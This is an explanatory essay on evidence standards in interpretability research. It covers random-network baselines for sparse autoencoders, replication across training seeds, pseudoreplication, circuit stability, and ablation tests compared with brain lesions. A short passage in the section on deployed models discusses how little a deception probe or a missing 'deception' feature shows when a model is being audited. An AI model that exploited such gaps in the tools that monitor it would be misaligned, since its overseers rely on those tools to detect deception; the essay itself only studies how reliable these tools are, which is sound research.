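Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often use a language model to score them. The model describes a feature from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature gets a high auto-interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

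Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions received similar automated interpretability scores. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that no token had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method does not give high scores to all features.

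The features in the random networks probably corresponded to real properties of the text. If a feature is active only on the word "Monday", a language model can describe it correctly and predict its activations perfectly, whether or not training produced it. The score measures whether the description is accurate, and is weak evidence about whether the network learned anything interesting.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised networks differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but features in the randomised networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show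 that features are abstract, because features from the noise control also had high entropy.

Other studies have found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, and a 2024 study found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks in their smallest models. They suggest that chess differs from language because many words and concepts in language are rare, so text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, though an earlier version of their paper had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

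In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder learns a direction for each feature, and they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in probing with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well in causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests, for example, whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

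These numbers make the autoencoders look worse than they are, because directions kept "close to random" could still change a good deal. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at 0.8 can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The probing result is more worrying, because completely random directions matched the trained ones at one setting (both scored 0.70). The probe used the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and some features in a set that large will match a concept by luck.

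Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 planted features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while reproducing about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of autoencoders in general, which is fair. A score that random directions can match is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but the features may still be there.

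### Choosing a null model

Different null models preserve different things, so each answers its own question.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | Do the activations contain any information about the property? |
| Random weights everywhere | The architecture and the inputs | Did training make a difference? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Also what the network learned about individual tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
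| One reinitialised block | Everything the other blocks learned | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Are individual neurons special, or would other directions do as well? |
| Early checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Did the result appear later in training? |

The wrong null model can make a test meaningless. Rotating the activations is a good control for a claim about single neurons, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. But a linear probe can use any mixture of neurons, so retraining it on rotated activations only rotates its weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, its score is exactly the same after every rotation, so every null score equals the observed one and p is always 1.

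Early checkpoints are copies of a network saved partway through training. Copies from one training run closely resemble one another, so a researcher can't treat 100 of them as 100 independent null networks in the formula for p. They are better suited to showing when a result appeared during training.

"Random weights" can mean several things. Heap and colleagues used Pythia's weights from before training in one comparison and drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in another. The second kind behaved more like the trained network, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Matching the size of the weights makes the test stricter, because a trained network then can't pass just by having larger weights.

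### When a random network keeps the information

A random network preserves much of the information in its input. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 768 activations by a random 768 × 768 matrix. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so a linear probe can undo the multiplication and read exactly what it could read before. Real layers also contain steps that a linear probe can't undo. This may explain why Pythia's random layers reduced the R² for places, though the layers still kept most of the information. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make the sparse structure of their inputs more pronounced.

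The salmon's active voxels were noise and would probably have disappeared in a second scan. A probe on a random BERT, by contrast, predicts the sentiment of reviews that the probe wasn't trained on, so the network does contain information about sentiment. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute that information to BERT's training.

A layer that does no better than random networks may therefore still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech in BERT's early and late layers. Their result counts only against the claim that training made parts of speech easier to read from those layers. The trained network might still use information that a random network merely passes along, and researchers can test this only by intervening.

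A comparison with random networks is also insensitive when the task is too easy. If a probe reaches 95 per cent accuracy on a random network, it can do little better on a trained one. Researchers can make the comparison more sensitive by choosing examples that can't be classified from individual words alone. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but give opposite verdicts, so a probe needs some trace of how the words combine to tell them apart. If the trained network's advantage grows on such pairs, it has probably learned something about combining words that a test on ordinary reviews would have missed.

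## Replication when a run can be repeated exactly

Even when a trained network beats a hundred random ones, replication is needed to check whether a second training run would turn out differently. Neuroscientists repeat trials in the same animal to average out noise, and they repeat experiments in new animals to support claims about a species. A thousand trials in each of two monkeys measure those monkeys very precisely, but the sample size for a claim about macaques is still two.

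A network with fixed weights computes the same activations and token probabilities every time it runs on a given text, so it has no equivalent of a repeated trial. Chatbots give different replies to the same question only because the program picks each token at random from those probabilities. If a researcher runs one prompt a thousand times, the result is a thousand copies of one number, with a standard error of zero even if the prompt is unrepresentative.

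The one small exception to exact repetition comes from rounding. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because the format cannot store the 1 next to such a large number, and gives 1 if it subtracts first. Different chips may add in different orders, so their activations can differ in the last digits. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then changes too. Averaging over machines would remove these differences, but they come from the hardware and are not evidence about the mechanism.

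An exact rerun is still a good check on the researcher. If a colleague runs the published code on the published weights and gets a different answer, one of them has made a mistake or left out a setting.

### What to vary instead

To get new evidence, researchers have to change something, and what they change determines which claim the result can support.

| What varies | Claim that a stable result supports |
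|---|---|
| Inputs of the same kind | This network does this on such inputs in general |
| Wordings and templates | The effect does not depend on one phrasing |
| The analyst's choices | The result does not depend on one method or setting |
| Seeds | This training recipe tends to produce the mechanism |
| Checkpoints | The mechanism persists as training continues |
| Architectures and sizes | Networks of different designs share the mechanism |

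Repeating an experiment across seeds is difficult because the same function can appear in different units. If unit 447 detects cars in one network, unit 12 may detect them in a network trained from another seed, or several units may do so together. Researchers therefore have to match parts by what they do or compare whole layers.

### Five networks and fifty thousand prompts

Researchers can also collect plenty of data at one level and make a claim about another. Suppose someone trains five networks from different seeds and measures how much ablating the third layer lowers the probability of the right answer, using 10,000 different prompts for each network. The fall averages 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between networks and 0.5 between prompts within a network.

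With m networks and n prompts for each, the standard error of the average is

standard error = √(σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(m × n))

where σ_b is the standard deviation between networks and σ_w the one within them. Here this is √(0.01/5 + 0.25/50,000), or about 0.045. A researcher who treats all 50,000 prompts as independent calculates 0.5/√50,000 instead, or about 0.002, which is twenty times too small. The fall of 0.06 then looks like 27 standard errors, when it is really about 1.3. With only five networks, the correct 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.18, so the researcher can't even be sure of the direction.

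Statisticians usually call this mistake pseudoreplication. If the average effect over all possible seeds were zero, the researcher in this example would still report a significant effect about 92 per cent of the time, and using more prompts would hardly help.

| Networks | Prompts for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.014 |

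Nobody could calculate the first row from a single network's data, which is probably why the mistake is so tempting.

Neuroscientists make the same mistake when they count 200 cells from three mice as 200 independent observations. The usual remedy is to average within each subject and analyse the averages. *Diffusion Inverse Filtering*, a study that trained classifiers on brain recordings, used five seeds for each of ten people. It averaged each person's results over the seeds and tested the ten averages rather than all fifty results. For the five networks above, the researcher would test five averages, one per network.

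### Networks retrained for comparison

The standard deviation of 0.1 between networks in the example is hypothetical. Measuring the real variation requires training the same network many times. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, did this with 25 copies of BERT that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training text. They wanted researchers to separate claims about a particular set of weights from claims about the procedure that produced it.

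One of the tests measured gender bias. A program built on each BERT decided whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between the program's preferences and the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. Accuracy hardly varied, at about 63 per cent, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a study of a single BERT could have reported a value anywhere in that range.

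Sellam and colleagues then trained each copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The scores still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the original range, but comparing each copy's scores before and after this training removed much of the variation between seeds. The average fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

They also trained 25 new copies from scratch on the swapped text. Their average correlation was 0.19. To test whether this was a real improvement on 0.26, they used a bootstrap that resampled both seeds and occupations, because all the networks were tested on the same 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.132, compared with 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. Resampling only the seeds would have made the improvement look clear, because it ignores the fact that the 60 occupations are also a sample.

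BERT fills in missing words, while chatbots are built from models that predict the next word. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten training runs of next-word models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, training became unstable and performance dropped. Otherwise, accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds. Anyone who trained only one model of the largest size would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these unstable runs.

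Networks with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, at 0.7. The researchers attributed this to all the models choosing the same wrong answers. So agreement between models trained from different seeds doesn't always mean they have learned the same thing.

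Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can also differ internally. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies each of two small image networks, changing only those weights. To compare the networks without matching individual units, they showed every network the same 1,000 images and measured how differently each layer responded to each pair of images. The resulting 499,500 distances agreed closely between networks in the early layers. In deeper layers, the shared variance fell to 71 per cent for one design and 44 per cent for the other, although the copies of each design differed by less than two percentage points in accuracy. Changing the starting weights had about as much effect as training on entirely different pictures of the same categories.

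Most of the disagreement was about individual pictures. The average positions of the ten categories, such as cats and trucks, shared 88 per cent of their variance in the final layer of the less consistent design. A claim that a network places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks would therefore probably replicate, but a claim about where it places one particular cat might not. The size of the disagreement also depends on how distance is defined, and a different definition raised the 44 per cent to 74.

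Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain to study several networks rather than one. The need varies by task. In *Visual perception of liquids*, researchers trained one design 100 times and found that the networks converged on very similar activity, almost identical in the first layer. The two results are hard to compare directly because the studies measured similarity differently. Still, a researcher can't assume either outcome without training at least a few copies.

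### The same algorithm in different heads

Researchers can also follow one network through its training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through up to 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small. In this task, a model given "When Ann and Bob met, Bob handed a book to" should continue with "Ann".

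In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads started and stopped contributing to the task during training. One head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task. To see whether the method had also changed, Tigges and colleagues split the circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and copying the other name. At each checkpoint, they ablated the heads thought to carry out a step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable, including in larger models. Hu and colleagues take this as a case where the explanation holds for the algorithm but not for the components.

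The evidence is good for this task but narrow. The tasks had to be easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same collection of text. Even within this family, the larger models used a type of head for spotting repeated names that the 160-million-parameter model lacked.

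### The price of another seed

Sellam and colleagues needed about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips to train one BERT model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to train larger models. They mention another group that trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each but did not release the checkpoints. By a common rule of thumb, the computation for a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would then take as much computation as about 8,500 of the largest PolyPythias runs, and nobody is likely to pay for ten such runs to check a circuit.

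Claims about what large models have in common therefore rest partly on small ones. The PolyPythias results give some support for this, since linguistic information built up along very similar curves during training at all five model sizes. But both unstable runs were at the largest size, which is a reason to be careful. Comparing large models from different companies is an alternative that takes little compute. If they all contain the same mechanism, that is strong evidence that large models share it, because their seeds, data and designs all differ. If they do not, nobody can tell which difference is responsible.

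### When one network is enough

Someone checking the safety of a deployed model may object that replication across seeds doesn't matter to them. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot refuses to help with weapons because of a particular group of attention heads. Every user deals with the same weights, so what another seed would have produced is irrelevant. In Sellam and colleagues' terms, a claim about this chatbot's heads is a claim about an artifact.

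The objection is right as long as the evidence also comes from that model, but often it does not. If researchers tested a deception probe on three open models and the company then relies on it for a fourth, the claim that the probe works on the fourth depends on how much networks differ, and the researchers have sampled only three.

Even when all the evidence comes from the deployed model, the choice of inputs and methods leaves much uncertain. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this uncertainty without retraining the models. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, mainly with EAP-IG. This refinement of Edge Attribution Patching averages the output's sensitivity over several points between the original and the altered input. For each task they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts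 and repeated the search on each.

They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

The effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact effects was about half their average. For the fast estimates, it was often larger than the average. But averaging the exact effects over 100 prompts reduces the variation to about 5 per cent of the average, which is fairly small. Much of the instability may come from the cut-off that decides which connections to keep, because a tiny change can remove a connection close to it. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, and add that a stable core might emerge if they gave more weight to the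 important connections.

Méloux and colleagues found that newly generated prompts of the same kind gave more similar circuits (0.79) than resampling the old prompts did, although new prompts should vary at least as much. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the prompts, so resampling may exaggerate instability when the circuit-finding method has a sharp cut-off. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 on at least 100 bootstrap samples. Given the discrepancy, I would want the score on new prompts reported as well.

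The choice of settings mattered even more than the choice of prompts. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to name a year later than a given one, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with only three in common. Both gave the same answer as the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts. On the indirect-object task, two circuits shared only one connection. This is less concerning because they had only six and nine connections, and each disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, so neither was a good explanation of the model.

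These results also bear on the work of Tigges and colleagues, who found their circuits with EAP-IG and used just 70 prompts for the indirect-object task. Some of the turnover in their circuits between checkpoints may be noise from the search. The head that stopped copying names is more reliable evidence of change, because they scored its behaviour directly.

### When the instrument has a seed

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because they are also networks trained from random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions, which read the feature from the activations, and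 the decoder directions, which write it back, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M, but only 30 per cent in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were also larger.

In a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear description does not guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature in one autoencoder has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

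More training data helps, though the usual scores may not show that it is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder at both sizes.

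Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and co-workers, who found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and fall into groups that span reproducible subspaces. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If autoencoders differ in this way, a claim about a subspace could replicate even though a claim about a single feature would not.

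### Seventy teams and one dataset

Neuroscientists have studied the analyst's choices on a larger scale. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was significantly active (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*).

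*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on brain imaging, calls the agreement between teams surprisingly low and reports that the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands. The teams largely agreed on some questions, with 84 per cent answering yes to one and about 6 per cent to others, but on five questions between 22 and 37 per cent said yes. When a third of teams say yes, two teams picked at random will disagree 44 per cent of the time. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later study of a method that measures blood oxygen with light, also found substantial variability between teams.

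Rescanning would not have exposed this problem, because every team had identical data. Rerunning a network that returns identical activations to everyone would not expose it either. But a network researcher can find out how much the choices matter without 70 teams, by writing down the reasonable settings in advance, running every combination and publishing all the results, as Méloux and colleagues did on a small scale with seven. Independent teams are still useful for choices one person would never think to question, such as which prompts count as examples of the behaviour.

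A deployed model also rarely stays the same for long. When the company trains it further, the result is a new checkpoint, in which different heads may perform the functions found earlier. The company can rerun its old prompts and code on this checkpoint, and the exact repetition provides new evidence because the network has changed.

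## Removing and restoring parts: necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A finding can hold across prompts, settings and seeds and still be wrong about what a part of the network does. To check what the part does, researchers usually follow neuroscience and interfere with it. If an animal can no longer do something after neuroscientists destroy or silence a brain region, they call the region necessary for that behaviour. If stimulating the region produces the behaviour, they call it sufficient. Because damage to a region might make the animal worse at everything, the usual evidence that a region is specific to a task is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs performance on the first task but not the second, and damage to another region does the reverse.

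Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, a page on a website about standards of evidence in interpretability, matches each of these to a network experiment. Ablation corresponds to the lesion. Activation patching corresponds to stimulation if researchers copy activations from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not. A double dissociation requires two circuits and two tasks, but according to the page, most studies only ablate one circuit and show that its own task suffers.

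To put numbers on this, let F be the average score for a behaviour over a set of prompts. Then

ablation effect = F(full network) − F(network without the circuit)

share restored = (F(patched) − F(corrupted)) / (F(clean) − F(corrupted))

The behaviour occurs in the clean run but not in the corrupted run. The patched run is the corrupted run with the circuit's clean activations copied in. In the toy network that scores film reviews, the clean input for negation is "not good", which scores −2, and the corrupted input is "good", which scores +2. Copying unit B's clean activation into the corrupted run moves the score to 0, so B restores (0 − 2)/(−2 − 2), or half, of the behaviour. Ablating B on "not good" removes the negative verdict altogether. B is therefore necessary for the verdict but not sufficient.

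A stricter test of sufficiency isolates the circuit. Researchers ablate everything else and calculate how much of the full network's score remains.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these tests on a language model is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small. That model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still try out methods on the same task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In this task, the model reads a sentence with two names and has to choose the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues scored it by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts.

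They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three "name mover" heads do the last of the three steps described earlier, copying the right name to the output. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with an average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

The 26 heads in the circuit are sufficient only together with parts that the explanation leaves out. When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference was still 3.10, or 87 per cent of the original, but they had left all the layers of ordinary units intact. When they ablated all of those layers except the first, the model could not do the task at all.

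The test of necessity was less successful. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, even though they had seemed to produce the answer. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name, and Wang and colleagues added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

A smaller circuit without the backup heads, and without some heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the larger circuit's 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the less complete explanation wins. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the isolated circuit should have about the same effect as removing K from the full model:

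incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(full network without K)|

If K is the three name movers, the smaller circuit fails badly while the full model still works, so the gap is large. The larger circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole group of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's score. The researchers acknowledged that their explanation was still missing something important.

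Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation without removing any part of the model. If the model picks the name that appears only once, repeating both names should make it err more often. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time after an extra sentence that repeated the right name, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when the extra sentence repeated the wrong name. They concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

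### Six circuits on trial

Their criteria had no fixed pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned similar criteria into significance tests and applied them to six published circuits.

The equivalence test runs the isolated circuit and the full model on the same prompts and counts how often the circuit scores higher. If the two are interchangeable, this should happen about half the time. The circuit fails if the data rule out every share between 40 and 60 per cent.

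For the independence test, the researchers ablate the circuit and score the rest of the network. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt. A permutation test checks whether the two scores are related.

The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit does not need. Shi and colleagues removed a connection and measured how much the score changed. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and measured the change when they removed one of that path's connections, which was presumably useless. They repeated this at least 1,000 times. A circuit fails if the data show, after a Bonferroni correction, that the effect of removing one of its own connections does not exceed the effects of 90 per cent of these random removals.

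| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: share of letters that are "x" | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction: continuing a repeated sequence | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring: next variable name in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
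| Greater-than: an end year later than the start year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The results for the two Tracr circuits suggest that the tests work, because the compiler built those circuits into the models. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Only the last two circuits come from GPT-2 Small, and both failed every test.

Both passes and failures on these tests are easy to misread. A circuit passes when the data fail to reject it, so using few prompts makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests pass a bad circuit. With many prompts, a trace of leftover information is enough to fail the independence test, because it allows no tolerance. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail, while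 one that was slightly ahead on half the prompts and far behind on the rest would pass.

Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, comparing each candidate circuit with 100 circuits built from random paths between the model's input and output. The candidate had to be convincingly better than 90 per cent of such circuits, which in practice meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. But both include connections that contribute little. The researchers could delete about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

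### When later parts make up the loss

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

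They distinguished two ways of measuring a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far the logit moves when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers react. The two are related by

total change = change in the layer's direct effect + change in the direct effects of later layers

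If later layers did not react, the last term would be zero. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

The compensation had two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after the researchers ablated layer 18. Late layers of ordinary units, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, also lowered it less. At 70 per cent compensation, a layer that adds 1.0 to a logit appears in an ablation test to add only 0.3.

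Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of their models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair partly offset the ablation of many later-layer heads in several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For some tokens, the logit even rose when the head was ablated. Because of this variation, the 70 per cent figure, measured by ablating whole layers on factual prompts, shouldn't be used as a correction factor for other ablations.

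Part of self-repair is arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed something like a backup system. Before the final prediction, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which one head supplies 1, and ablating the head also shrinks the stream by 5 per cent. The remaining 9 becomes 9/0.95, or about 9.5, so the logit falls by about 0.5 instead of 1, even though no other part has changed what it does. On average, this rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, a figure that Rushing and Nanda offer only as a rough indication.

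Another part comes from neurons that counteract earlier heads. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over its function. Both 1.0 and 0.3 are correct measurements, and which one to use depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the head contributes or what the network would lose without it.

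Circuit searches can tolerate a good deal of this compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out after losing much of their apparent effect. Errors mainly affect borderline parts, though a search can miss a part entirely if others fully compensate for its removal.

### Do brains get a chance to adapt?

Mechanistic Validity concludes that ablating part of a network is a weaker test than it appears, and suggests that lesioning an animal is a better one. According to the site, an animal cannot adapt to a lesion and its deficit is permanent. A network loses a part instantly and cannot recalibrate, so some of the drop in performance may reflect the sudden disruption rather than the part's importance.

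The claim about brains does not hold in general. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared sudden silencing with permanent damage in the same areas. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern, then injected a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons in part of the motor cortex. The rats could no longer do the task, and most researchers would have concluded that the area was necessary for it. But one injection accidentally damaged a rat's cortex, so the team deliberately destroyed the area in other animals. After these permanent lesions, the skill came back on its own.

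The songbird experiments mentioned earlier showed the same contrast and revealed its cause. Otchy and colleagues found that silencing NIf, a song area, also disturbed HVC, another song area downstream. After a lesion, HVC's activity and the song both recovered within days. Much of the initial disruption to the song had come from HVC's reaction to the sudden loss of input.

Other studies support this. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds whose inhibitory neurons in HVC itself were, in large part, permanently muted. Their song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned almost to its original form, although some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal. The effect of losing NIf also depends on age. In adult birds, it disrupts the order of the song for hours or days, but in young birds that are still learning, inactivating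 NIf returns the song to an earlier, babbling stage, according to *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird*.

Ablating part of a network is therefore more like silencing a brain area than a lesion. The site is right that the rest of the network may malfunction after a sudden loss, which makes the part look more important than it is. But self-repair within the same run makes parts look less important than they are, and the site lists this "hydra effect" among the ways an ablation can mislead. Since the errors go in both directions, "weaker" is a poor description of the problem.

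The two kinds of experiment also answer different questions. To explain how a fixed network produces its answer, researchers need to know what it relies on now. Whether it could learn to manage without a part is a separate question, and the birds' recovery is evidence only about that one. Network researchers can study both by ablating a part and then training the network further without it. They can also save checkpoints during that training to see what takes over.

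Mechanistic Validity proposes a test in the other direction. Researchers would train GPT-2 Small to stop identifying indirect objects and then check whether the name movers had lost their tendency to copy names. This would be interesting, but a negative result would be hard to interpret, because training might suppress the answer somewhere after the name movers and leave them unchanged.

### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves out

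Some neuroscientists would like to drop the words "necessary" and "sufficient". Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that her colleagues use them too loosely. In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the result whatever else is true, as being a bachelor guarantees being unmarried. A journal article may call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry.

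Lindsay's more serious point is that whether stimulating a brain area produces a behaviour depends on the state of all the circuits between that area and the muscles, which the experimenter usually cannot measure. A slightly different experiment may put those circuits in a different state and lead to the opposite conclusion. She reports a proposal by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara to replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing". The new terms are more modest, but a reader still would not know from them which conditions the result depended on.

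Necessity is also conditional, since an area that animals can do without in one experiment may still matter in another. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it. A researcher who relied on those studies might never have discovered that activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval.

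Full access answers part of this criticism. A network researcher can record every activation between the circuit and the output, so the conditions behind a claim of sufficiency can be identified. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit applies to a specific set of conditions, including intact layers of ordinary units, sentences from 15 templates and a particular way of ablating heads.

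### Removing several parts at once

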